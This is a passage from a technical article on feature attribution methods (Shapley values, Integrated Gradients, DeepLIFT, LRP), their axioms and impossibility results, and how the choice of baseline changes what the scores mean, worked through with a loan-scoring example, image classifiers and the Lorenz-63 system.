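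Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards from the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). It distributes the whole prediction score rather than a difference from a baseline. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains that the relevance values in each layer add up to that score. Lundberg and Lee fit the method into their definition by treating it as DeepLIFT with every unit's reference activation set to zero.

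That differs slightly from using an input of zeros, because a network can have constant terms that keep its units active when the input is zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that ε-LRP, a common version of the method, matches DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no constant terms and its nonlinear units output zero when their input is zero. The loan model would fail the first condition, since it scores an all-zero applicant at 10. Sharing out the full score means dividing 16 points among the features, whereas DeepLIFT would divide only the 6 points above that baseline score.

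The other three methods that Lundberg and Lee include use the Shapley formula but differ in how they calculate v(S). Shapley regression values rely on retraining, so the base value is the prediction of a model trained on no features. Shapley sampling values, Lundberg and Lee's name for Štrumbelj and Kononenko's approach, average the original model's output over values of the absent features. Quantitative Input Influence, a broader framework for measuring the effect of inputs, includes nearly the same calculation, developed independently.

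### Three choices behind each method

Covert and colleagues extend this comparison to 26 methods, including some that don't produce additive scores. They describe each method by how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the effects. These three choices are independent, so any combination is possible, and they built more than 60 new methods this way in their experiments.

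Every row of the loan regression table replaces absent features with zeros and examines the model's score, so the rows differ only in how they summarize the trials. Another possible summary is the average output when a feature is on, which RISE uses for image patches. It would give income 17, debt 9 and the job 13. Debt's score is positive but below the average of 12 over all trials, so it doesn't mean that debt helps the applicant. Eight of the methods select a set of important features instead of giving scores.

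A feature's contribution can change sign depending on which behaviour of the model we explain. Suppose the lender later learns that 12 would have been the right score for this applicant. Switching on the job raises the score from 12 to 16, so its contribution is +4 if we explain the prediction. If we explain the model's accuracy instead, the job's contribution is negative, because switching it on raises the squared error from 0 to 16.

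Several well-known methods differ only in how they remove features. The updated version of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method, Quantitative Input Influence, SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it, and Kernel SHAP all explain the prediction and summarise it with Shapley values. But they fill in absent features from different distributions, so their scores for the same prediction can differ even if each calculation is exact. The removal step is therefore part of the definition, and a report of "Shapley values" that doesn't describe it is incomplete.

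### The cost of 2^M trials

Each extra feature doubles the number of masked inputs. A picture with 40 patches has about 1.1 trillion, which would take 35 years to run at a thousand predictions per second. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 methods for avoiding this computation.

Some methods rely on the structure of the model. In a linear model with a single baseline, each Shapley value is the feature's coefficient times x_i − r_i. For models made of decision trees, the interventional version of TreeSHAP computes the values exactly, in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of baselines. This works because each final branch depends only on the features along its path. FastSHAP trains a second model to predict the scores in one step, so most of the computation happens before anyone asks for an explanation.

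Methods that work with any model run only a sample of the trials, by switching features one at a time in random orders or by fitting a regression, as Kernel SHAP does. A simple improvement is to pair each sampled trial with its opposite, in which every switch is reversed. In the loan example, income alone scores 18 and its opposite, debt and job, scores 4. The difference of 14 should equal φ_I − φ_D − φ_J. The applicant scores 6 more than the baseline, which should equal φ_I + φ_D + φ_J. Adding the two equations gives 2φ_I = 20, so these four trials are enough to find income's Shapley value of 10.

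This is exact only because the loan model has no interactions among three or more features. Pairing also reduces the error for other models, and Fumagalli and colleagues proved why. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which stays the same when all the switches are reversed, and an odd part, which changes sign. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and subtracting one member of a pair from the other removes the even part.

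Their estimator, OddSHAP, estimates only the odd part. They compared it with ten alternatives on eight tasks with 14 to 101 features, using roughly 100 trials per feature, and it had the best average rank. On the largest task, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for LeverageSHAP, an improved variant of Kernel SHAP, and 2.7 for sampling random orders.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) chooses each new pair of trials based on the results of earlier ones. Choosing takes computing time, so the method helps only if the model is slow enough to run. On average, it had a lower error than the best fixed sampling schemes in the same total time once each prediction took about a tenth of a second and a few thousand predictions were enough. All these error figures measure how far an estimate is from the exact Shapley values for a given value function, so a more accurate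 estimator does not correct for a poorly chosen baseline.

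## Do the axioms single out one correct explanation?

The methods in the last section gave income from 8 to 12 points for the same applicant and baseline. One way to choose between methods is to list axioms, or properties that any reasonable explanation should have, and check which methods satisfy them all. Lundberg and Lee propose three such axioms.

Local accuracy requires the base value plus the scores to equal f(x). This rules out scoring each feature by switching it off alone, which gave scores totaling 10 when the gap to explain was 6. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature that is off in the explained input. Consistency requires that if switching on a feature raises the output at least as much in a second model as in the first, whatever the other switches are, the feature's score must be at least as high in the second. For example, if the lender doubled the term I·J,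 the job's score should not fall.

Under Lundberg and Lee's theorem, only Shapley values have all three properties "for a given simplified input mapping". This mapping, h_x, contains the baseline, so changing the baseline can change the Shapley values. With the baseline (0, 0, 0), they are 10 for income, −6 for debt and 2 for the job, on a base value of 10. With the earlier baseline of (3, 1, 0), they are 2.5, −3 and 3.5, on a base value of 13. Both explanations have all three properties, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either, even though the job has the smallest effect in the first and the largest in the second.

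Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit in this way. In one story, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earned $1 for each correct answer by its best scorer, or $5 in total. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In this story and another about symptoms, people's answers were much closer to the Shapley values than to the other methods' results. This supports the rule for dividing the credit but doesn't test the choice of baseline, because the story already fixes the baseline at a score of zero for a man who answers nothing.

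Missingness has little effect here, because every feature of the input being explained is on. It matters only if something is missing from the input itself, for example because a measurement failed. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, finds that Lundberg and Lee's formula fails in that case. In an example with one of three switches off, the scores add up to 1 although the output rises by 2. His corrected formula leaves the missing feature out of the calculation.

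### Why symmetry has to be an assumption

Lundberg and Lee rely on a 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young, which also requires symmetry, meaning that two features with the same effect in every combination must get the same score. Lundberg and Lee thought that consistency already implied this. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows that it does not, using a product of three features as a counterexample, although a product of two is enough.

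Suppose f = x₁·x₂, x = (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), and we always switch on feature 1 first. The output stays at 0, so feature 1 gets 0. Switching on feature 2 then raises the output to 1, so feature 2 gets 1. These scores differ from the Shapley values, which are (½, ½), but they still add up to the total change in output, and missingness doesn't apply. They are also consistent, because each score is the change in output when that feature is switched on. If that change is at least as large in another model, so is the score.

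Van Batenburg confirms the objection with a counterexample of his own. He traces the error to a step where Lundberg and Lee swap the two features, which is valid only if symmetry already holds. His corrected theorem restores the symmetry axiom. Lundberg and Lee do not appear to have published a reply. Sarpong and Commey still state the theorem without symmetry in their 2026 survey.

The fix is easy, and few people would want scores that depend on the order of the columns. Still, it shows that the equal split of the applicant's 4 joint points comes from symmetry, since consistency alone would also allow all 4 to go to the job. Symmetry also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey point out that changing the baseline for x₁·x₂ to (1, 0) makes (0, 1) the right answer, because only feature 2 differs from the baseline.

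Shortcuts can also lose the guarantee. Deep SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version for neural networks, applies Shapley values to one layer at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a network that computes x₁·x₂·x₃, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of zeros. The scores are ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, but ½, ¼ and ¼ if it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, even though the function is the same. Applying Shapley values to the whole network would give each feature ⅓ in both cases.

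### Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and Najmi object more broadly that Shapley's axioms concern the value function v, whereas people want guarantees about the model f. Each way of defining v from f produces its own "unique" Shapley values. They therefore looked for axioms about f itself, and adapted theorems from economics about sharing the cost of a service.

The result covers Baseline Shapley, their name for Shapley values with a single baseline, which is what the loan example has used so far. It also covers Integrated Gradients. Both methods produce scores that add up to f(x) − f(r), which Sundararajan and Najmi treat as part of the problem, and they share four further properties:

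- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Dummy: a feature that the model never uses gets zero.
- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units or zero point, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the scores alone.
- Symmetry: if the model treats two features alike, and they have equal values in x and equal values in r, they get equal scores.

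Infinitely many methods have these properties, so each uniqueness result adds another. For Baseline Shapley, it is demand monotonicity: if raising a feature never lowers the output, then raising its value in the explained input never lowers its score. For Integrated Gradients, it is proportionality: if the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values. With the baseline r taken as given and under some technical conditions, each method is the only one that has its five properties.

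Integrated Gradients does not use on/off switches. It moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the explained input, averages each feature's slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the feature's total change:

φ_i = (x_i − r_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (r + α(x − r)) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x. For the loan applicant and a baseline of zeros, the slope for income is 2 + J. Since J rises from 0 to 1, the average slope is 2.5 and income gets 4 × 2.5 = 10. Debt gets −6 and the job gets 2, the same as the Shapley values. The calculation does pass through applicants with half a permanent job, which the formula accepts even though no such applicant exists. It also needs slopes, so it can't explain models built from decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps.

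The methods disagree about more complicated interactions. Take f = (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), with a baseline of zeros. The output is 216, and expanding the cube shows where it comes from:

| Term | Value | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁³ | 125 | 125 and 0 | 125 and 0 |
| 3x₁²x₂ | 75 | 37.5 and 37.5 | 50 and 25 |
| 3x₁x₂² | 15 | 7.5 and 7.5 | 5 and 10 |
| x₂³ | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
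| Total | 216 | 170 and 46 | 180 and 36 |

Baseline Shapley splits each joint term equally between the two inputs. Integrated Gradients splits it in proportion to their powers, so x₁ gets two thirds of the term with x₁². The total attributions from Integrated Gradients are in the ratio 5 to 1, the same as the input values, and Sundararajan and Najmi find this a bit more principled.

The minimum of two numbers is a better example in favor of Baseline Shapley. At (5, 1), again with a baseline of zero, Baseline Shapley gives each feature ½, while Integrated Gradients gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. At (0.9, 1), Integrated Gradients gives the first feature the whole output, 0.9. So raising the first value from 0.9 to 5 lowers its score from 0.9 to 0, although raising a number can never lower the minimum. No method can satisfy both proportionality and demand monotonicity along with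 the shared properties.

### What nobody can infer from the scores

Even a method with all the desired properties may not answer the question a reader has in mind. Suppose two lenders use only income, in tens of thousands, and their models run in straight lines between these points:

| Income | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A's score | 10 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Lender B's score | 10 | 17 | 16 | 15 |

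For an applicant with an income of 4 and a baseline of 0, any method whose scores add up to the change in the model's output must give income +6 under both lenders' models. But earning a little more would help the applicant with lender A and hurt them with lender B.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a general version in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024). Suppose a method is complete (its scores add up) and linear (in a model without interactions, each feature gets the score it would get alone). Then for any two ways a model might respond to a feature near the explained input, there are two models, one with each behaviour, in which the feature gets the same score. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions, so no rule that uses their scores to decide between the two behaviours can guarantee better results than guessing.

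The theorem assumes that the baseline, or some of the reference distribution, lies outside the range in question. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that bend as lender B's does, which is true of ordinary neural networks. If the reader knows that the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem limits what a reader can infer from the scores. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, which isn't quite right, because the methods do meet them.

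A worst-case theorem might matter little in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset, varied individual features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the scores predicted the model's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

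Part of this poor result probably comes from how the scores are interpreted. In one of the two tasks, a high score counts as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. But the loan applicant's income had a score of −6 against a baseline of 60,000, even though earning more would help. A baseline of average values produces wrong signs like this for below-average features, even in a linear model. Using minimum values as the baseline avoids this, and Integrated Gradients generally did better with that baseline.

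Slopes are reliable for questions about very small changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs. Checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels may take about 20,000 runs, even if its output can't change too abruptly. But an applicant needs only one run to find out what another 10,000 of income would do.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with feature rankings across retrained models. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models may rely on either. A ranking then can't be faithful to each model and also stay the same after retraining, unless it declares a tie, which leaves it incomplete. The proof checker Lean has verified this result. It doesn't rule out a faithful explanation of one fixed model.

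### High scores for irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) attack Shapley values more directly in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. Their example has four features, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 only if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. At (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. Fixing the last three features at 0 guarantees this output whatever x₁ is, and x₁ is not in any smallest set of features that guarantees it. Marques-Silva and Huang therefore call feature 1 irrelevant. But its Shapley value is 0.172, while each of the others gets −0.120.

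They checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 1.9% of them, an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score for at least one input. This happens in about 0.16% of all combinations of function and input. An irrelevant feature outranks at least one relevant feature in about 10% of combinations. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can have the largest absolute score whenever there are four or more features.

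These scores come from averaging the output over all values of the absent features, with equal weight. Fixing x₁ at 0 doubles that average from 3/16 to 3/8, so feature 1 gets a positive score. Using a single baseline instead doesn't necessarily help. With (1, 1, 1, 1) as the baseline, feature 1 gets ¼ and the others get −1/12 each. With (0, 1, 0, 0), where the output is 1, feature 2 gets −1 and the others get 0.

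Marques-Silva and Huang reject the defence that feature 1's positive sign explains its score, because the feature plays no part in producing or changing the prediction. Whether their objection holds depends on what the reader wants to know. Changing any one of the other features would flip the output when x₁ is 0, but no change to them could flip it when x₁ is 1. Feature 1 is therefore relevant to someone who wants to know how easily the output could change, even though it is irrelevant to what guarantees the output.

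The fullest reply comes from the critics' own group. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) blame the value function and keep the Shapley formula. For example, v(S) could be 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. Feature 1 would then get 0 and the others ⅓ each. This removes the problem by changing what the scores measure. They remain critical of SHAP as people use it. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), they call the adoption of Shapley values a prime example of a provable lack of rigour and review logic-based methods as an alternative.

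*Explainable AI needs formalization* instead defines a feature as relevant if it has any statistical link to the outcome in the data. Suppose a model must predict a signal from two sensors, one that records the signal plus noise and one that records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second sensor has no statistical link to the signal, yet SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give it credit. Their attributions describe the model fairly, since it does use the second sensor, but they would mislead someone looking for causes of the outcome.

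### Building scores from simple models

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think the usual axioms are too restrictive. They consider methods that are linear, are complete for a fixed baseline, and give unused features a score of zero. If the model is smooth and the method is stable under small changes to the model, the method's scores equal slope × (x_i − r_i) plus a remainder. The bound on the remainder grows with the model's curvature and the number of features. All such methods therefore agree on linear models, which have no curvature, but the bound allows large disagreements about a curved model with thousands of input pixels.

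One approach keeps only the linearity axiom and starts from models simple enough to explain directly. With two features between 0 and 1, such a model outputs 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. Feature 1 gets credit equal to the rectangle's height if its value lies within the rectangle's horizontal range. If the rectangle is tall, feature 2 hardly restricts the output, so most of the credit should go to feature 1. Similarly, feature 2 gets credit equal to the rectangle's width if its value lies within the vertical range.

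Any continuous model on this square is approximately a sum of many small rectangles, each multiplied by the model's output there. Adding up their scores and shrinking the rectangles gives

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy,

which is the average output when feature 1 keeps its actual value and feature 2 takes every value from 0 to 1 equally often. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), each feature gets ½, as with Shapley values and a baseline of zeros. For x₁ + x₂, each gets 1.5, so the scores add up to 3 although the output is 2. And if the model is simply f = x₁, feature 2 still gets ½, even though the model never uses it.

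Taimeskhanov and Garreau can recover several existing methods by giving the rectangles different starting scores. They also show that any linear method whose scores change little when the model's outputs change little is a weighted sum, or integral, of those outputs, but someone still has to choose the weights. The formula above gives every value of the absent feature equal weight, so the reference distribution is uniform.

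## What does a fixed baseline make the scores mean?

The scores from Baseline Shapley, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT add up to f(x) − f(r), so they explain why the model's output for x differs from its output for the baseline r. Changing the baseline changes which difference the scores explain, even though the model and the prediction stay the same.

### Three explanations of the same loan score

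The all-zero baseline makes the arithmetic easy, but a lender would probably have other baselines in mind. One is a typical applicant. Suppose this person earns 50,000, owes 10,000 and has a permanent job, so r = (5, 1, 1). Another is a borrower whom the lender recently approved, who earns 60,000, owes 20,000 and has a permanent job, so r = (6, 2, 1). Both of them score 22. The Shapley values for the applicant who scores 16 are:

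| Baseline | f(r) | 16 − f(r) | Income | Debt | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (0, 0, 0) | 10 | +6 | +10 | −6 | +2 |
| Typical applicant (5, 1, 1) | 22 | −6 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Approved borrower (6, 2, 1) | 22 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, everyone being compared has a permanent job, so each 10,000 of income adds 3 points and each 10,000 of debt subtracts 3. The applicant earns 10,000 less than the typical applicant and owes 10,000 more, and each difference lowers the score by 3 points. Compared with the approved borrower, the applicant earns 20,000 less and owes the same, so income accounts for all 6 points.

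Income's score is +10 in the first row and negative in the other two. "Your income helped" is true compared with earning nothing, but false compared with earning 50,000 or 60,000. All three explanations are correct, but a reader who sees only the scores can't tell which baseline produced them.

Even baselines with the same output can give different explanations. The typical applicant and the approved borrower both score 22, so both explanations divide up the same gap of −6, but only one attributes any of it to debt. In the other, debt scores 0 because the applicant and the baseline have the same debt. Paying off 10,000 would add 3 points whichever baseline the lender used, but an applicant who saw the 0 might conclude that paying off debt was pointless.

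The scores can be large even when there is no gap. Someone who earns 20,000, has no debt and has a permanent job also scores 16. With that person as the baseline, income gets +6 and debt gets −6.

For any baseline (r_I, r_D, r_J), the Shapley values are

φ_I = (4 − r_I) × [2 + (1 + r_J)/2]

φ_D = −3 × (2 − r_D)

φ_J = (1 − r_J) × (4 + r_I)/2.

The job's score depends on the baseline's income, because the model gives a permanent job more points at higher incomes. The job gets 2 points against a baseline with no job and no income, but 5 against a baseline with no permanent job and an income of 60,000. Adjusting the baseline's income to get a more sensible score for income therefore changes the job's score too. Debt doesn't interact with anything in this model, so its score depends only on the baseline's debt.

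### Why a feature at its baseline value scores zero

The zeros in the table arise because Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give a score of zero to any feature that has the same value in the explained input and in the baseline. Switching such a feature on changes nothing, whatever else is on, so every difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is zero, and so is their average, the Shapley value. The Integrated Gradients score is also zero because it is the average slope multiplied by x_i − r_i.

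A fixed baseline can hide the main reason for a prediction. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A patient has a reading of 0, which would be fatal, and the model predicts a high risk. If the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar gets a score of 0. Its effect on the risk is included in f(r), the model's output for the baseline, where readers are unlikely to look for an explanation. A healthy patient's normal reading would get a large score for lowering the risk, because it is compared with a reading of 0.

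The same thing happens with colours. In one of Sturmfels and colleagues' examples, an image classifier called Inception V4 correctly recognises a killer whale, but Integrated Gradients with a black baseline doesn't highlight the black parts of the whale. A white baseline would miss the white parts, and any other single-colour baseline would miss the parts that match it. This is partly what a baseline is for, since a feature that counts as missing shouldn't get credit. But here black marks missing pixels and is also the colour of most of the whale.

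Yes/no features are affected even more often, because they have only two possible values. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* that if 0 means something is absent, an all-zero baseline gives its absence no credit. The LIME paper's flu explanation listed the patient's lack of fatigue as evidence against flu. An all-zero baseline would rule out that entry if "no fatigue" were coded as 0.

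The choice of which category to code as 0 is often arbitrary. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With an all-zero baseline, a man's gender gets a score of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, even though the person and the predictions are the same.

The loan model has the same weakness. If the lender's form recorded "no permanent job" as 1 and a permanent job as 0, an all-zero baseline would describe a person with a permanent job and no income or debt. This person would still score 10, so the gap would still be 6, but income would get 12 points instead of 10, and the job would get 0 instead of 2. Changing a feature's zero point is guaranteed to leave the attribution scores unchanged only if the user converts the baseline too, and a user who keeps entering zeros doesn't.

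An average baseline avoids the coding problem, at least for a linear model. In Chen and colleagues' example, gender gets the same score under either coding. But the average person is then half male and half female, which nobody in the data is, and an average makes even less sense for a category with several unordered values. Also, features at their average value now get a score of 0, even if the model uses them. The man in the example is of average height and weight, so the model uses both features but both get 0.

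Users may switch between a baseline of zeros and a baseline of averages without noticing. Before training a model, developers often standardise the data by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its spread. As Izzo and colleagues note, the two baselines are then the same.

### What each image baseline assumes

A picture has no obvious equivalent of a typical applicant, so researchers have tried several ways to make an "empty" version of it. Sturmfels and colleagues compare four alternatives to a plain colour. The table also includes LIME's default, the patch average.

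| Baseline | What replaces a pixel | Assumption | What tends to get too little credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Zero brightness | Black means that nothing is there | Black parts of an object |
| Patch average | The average colour of its patch | Only variation within a patch carries information | Patches of nearly uniform colour |
| Blurred | A weighted average of the pixel and its neighbours | Fine detail carries the information | Smooth areas |
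| Uniform noise | A random value from the whole range | All values are equally likely, and neighbouring pixels are unrelated | Pixels that happen to be close to their replacement |
| Gaussian noise | Its own value plus a random amount | Disturbing a pixel removes its information | Pixels that the noise barely changes |
| Maximum distance | The darkest or brightest possible value, whichever is farther away | The most different image can stand for no image | No particular colour |

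With the maximum-distance baseline, every pixel differs from its replacement by at least half the possible range, which seems to solve the blindness problem completely. But Sturmfels and colleagues object that this baseline contains a lot of information about the original image. Bright areas become black and dark areas become white, so the outline of a killer whale would still be visible, as in a photographic negative.

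It also makes the scores hard to compare with each other. In the model that adds up brightness, a pixel of 0.9 is replaced by 0 and scores +0.9, while a pixel of 0.4 is replaced by 1 and scores −0.6. The model treats both pixels the same way, but their scores have opposite signs because their replacements differ.

Gaussian noise gives a family of baselines that vary with the amount of noise. With very little noise, the explanation compares the picture with a slightly grainy copy of itself. As the noise increases, the baseline approaches uniform noise, because values have to stay within the valid range. Gaussian and uniform baselines are both random, so a single noise image may leave speckles in the explanation, and a different one would leave them in different places. Averaging over many noise images reduces this effect.

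For Integrated Gradients, the baseline also determines which intermediate images the network processes. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the network's output as a picture changed gradually from the baseline to the original. The output for the correct class rose early and then flattened, so most of the credit came from images close to the baseline. With a black baseline, these are very dark versions of the photograph.

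Sokol and Flach give an example of how much the filler can matter. A classifier identified a photograph of a husky as "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. They then covered every patch of the image except one. The probability was still 77% when they filled each covered patch with its own average colour, but it fell to 9% when they used black.

Hiding almost the whole dog thus lowers the classifier's output by 6 percentage points when the filler is average colours and by 74 with the other filler. An explanation based on average colours has very little change to divide among the patches, so it could suggest that no part of the picture matters much. Sokol and Flach explain that patches tend to follow the edges of objects, so their average colours still differ along those edges. They form a coarse mosaic of the dog, which is apparently enough for the classifier to recognise it.

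When they varied the number of patches, they also compared eight fillers on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and measured how far the probability of the original class moved as they covered more patches. Black, white, red, green, blue and pink had similar effects, and so did giving each patch a random colour. Only the average colour hid less, which is a good reason to avoid it if the aim is to hide what a patch contains. The other fillers aren't necessarily interchangeable, because two fillers can change the output by similar amounts over many photographs and still credit different patches in any one of them. Using a single colour also assumes that the classifier doesn't associate it with any class. A classifier that has learned to link blue with sea and sky may not treat a blue patch as missing.

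Sturmfels and colleagues do not recommend any of these baselines as the best. Each suits someone who accepts its assumption, but the assumptions are about pictures in general, and a user usually wants to know about one object in one picture.

### The search for a neutral baseline

The scores would be simpler to interpret if every model had a neutral input, one that stood for no information. Sundararajan and colleagues believed that most deep networks have one. They suggested a black image for object recognition and, for text, zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. They also advised developers to check that the model's output for the baseline is close to zero. If it is, the scores add up to roughly f(x), and a reader can treat them as shares of the output without thinking about the baseline.

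In the loan example, at least two people score exactly 0. One earns 10,000, owes 40,000 and has no permanent job. The other earns 40,000, owes 60,000 and has no permanent job. Against either of them, the scores add up to the applicant's full 16 points:

| Baseline with an output of 0 | Income | Debt | Job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4, 0) | +7.5 | +6 | +2.5 | 16 |
| (4, 6, 0) | 0 | +12 | +4 | 16 |

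The total no longer depends on the baseline, but each feature's share of it still does. Although the model subtracts points for debt, debt has a large positive score in both rows because the applicant owes less than the two people used as baselines. A reader who followed the advice to ignore the baseline could not know this.

A near-zero output isn't always neutral. If a model chooses between "repay" and "default" and the two probabilities add up to 100%, an input with almost no chance of default describes a very good borrower, one who is almost certain to repay. The problem is smaller with a thousand classes, because an image can have a low probability for every one of them.

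Izzo and colleagues therefore put the neutral point where the decision changes. If the lender approves applicants who score at least 19, the baseline should score 19. The attribution scores then explain why this applicant fell 3 points short, which is probably closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know. Bach and colleagues had already argued that a baseline should lie on the boundary between two classes.

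But many inputs lie on a boundary. One person who scores 19 earns 50,000, owes 20,000 and has a permanent job. Compared with this baseline, the applicant falls short only on income, which gets −3. Another person with the same score earns 40,000, owes 10,000 and has a permanent job. With that baseline, debt gets the −3 instead. Fixing the baseline's output gives one equation with as many unknowns as there are features.

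Izzo and colleagues recognise that infinitely many inputs share the neutral output, and they narrow the choice with what they call fair baselines. A fair baseline makes every feature equally favourable by the standards of the data. For the loan model, we would pick a percentage p and give the baseline a higher income than p% of applicants and a lower debt than p% of applicants. At p = 0, the baseline has the worst value of every feature, and at p = 100 the best. If the output changes smoothly as p rises, it must pass through 19 at some p, and the input at that p is the baseline.

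This convention is sensible and has a clear meaning, because the baseline is an applicant on the borderline who is equally strong in every respect. But it requires features that vary smoothly. Job type has only two values, so it switches from 0 to 1 at some p. The score then jumps by the baseline's income and may skip 19.

Finding a baseline is harder for ordinary neural networks, because the proof covers only a single-layer network in which each feature moves the output in one direction. For deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues rewrite the model as many single-layer networks and work backwards from the output to find a baseline for each one that receives the inputs. The explanation uses all these baselines at once, so a lender can no longer describe a single borderline applicant. The computation needed for the search also grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

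One study compared a neutral baseline with zeros, averages, the maximum-distance baseline and samples from the data, using 100 artificial datasets and records of credit card defaults. As features were removed, only the neutral baseline always brought the model steadily towards complete uncertainty. That result largely follows from the design, because the model's output at the neutral baseline is 50%, which is complete uncertainty between two classes. A second test retrained the model without the features that each explanation ranked highest. Samples from the data did best on the artificial datasets and the neutral baseline did best on the credit card data, so this test gives no clear reason to prefer either.

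A third proposal is to find a neutral replacement for each feature separately. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) gives the example of the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a text classifier labels negative. Lu treats "plot" as one of the words that support the negative label. But when "confusing" is replaced by the sampled word "brief", the classifier gives "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative, and replacing "plot" with "practice" raises that to 51%. Measured against "practice", "plot" seems to make the review much less negative, because the replacement adds evidence of its own.

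Lu concludes that a good replacement x′_i should carry no information about the class y, so that p(y | x′_i) = p(y). To avoid estimating p(y), the method favors words that leave the classifier as uncertain as possible. It gives each masked text a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher the less certain the classifier is about the replacement, rather than searching for the best word.

The principle is attractive, but the shortcuts change it. If 5% of emails are spam, a word that carries no information should leave the probability of spam at 5%. A word that leaves the filter completely uncertain raises that probability to 50%, so the word is strong evidence of spam. A word can also be uninformative alone but decisive in combination with another, such as "not" before "good". Lu accepts that the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

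The weighting causes another problem because Lu's algorithm multiplies only the output for the text without the feature by the weight. If a classifier gives every text an 80% probability of being negative, the weight is 0.72, and each word gets a score of 0.8 − 0.72 × 0.8, or about 0.22, although no word has any effect. The scores therefore no longer add up to f(x) − f(r), and unused features no longer get a score of zero.

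Lu reports that the weighting improved explanations of the language model BERT in five text-classification tasks, as measured by hiding the top-ranked words. With random replacements, the correlation with a human researcher's rankings rose from 0.10 to 0.23 for film reviews but hardly changed for spoken commands (0.129 to 0.132). With replacements chosen to fit the sentence, the correlation for spoken commands fell from 0.165 to 0.095. So the weights may help to rank words, but they don't provide a neutral baseline.

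Chen and colleagues doubt that a neutral, uninformative baseline necessarily exists, and this seems the safer view. A model may have one input that gives a low output and another that gives a borderline output, but neither means "unknown". For this reason, people often use a range of baselines instead of one. A borderline baseline still suits someone who wants to know why an applicant fell on one side of the line, but someone who asked how the applicant differed from last month's customers would need a different baseline.

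### Baselines in models of physical systems

In physics, researchers can sometimes say exactly what a baseline would mean in the real world. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, worked with Lorenz-63, a much-studied chaotic system loosely derived from the motion of a heated fluid. Its state consists of three numbers, which change according to

dX/dt = 10(Y − X), dY/dt = X(28 − Z) − Y, dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z.

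Over time, the state traces two loops that look like a butterfly's wings. A system that started with X, Y and Z all at zero would stay there, because all three rates of change would be zero. But a system moving around the wings never reaches that state. The average state is not obviously a better baseline, because averaging points on two separate wings may give a state that never occurs.

Higgs and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the system's state a short time ahead. Its predictions were almost perfect (R² = 0.9999), and they explained them with seven methods. In the region between the wings, a small change can send the system into the other loop, and the slopes show that the forecast is especially sensitive to Y there. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value implies a baseline of zero. As in the blood-sugar example, this makes important values look unimportant: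 X and Y decide which way the system goes, but they get little credit because both are close to zero in this region.

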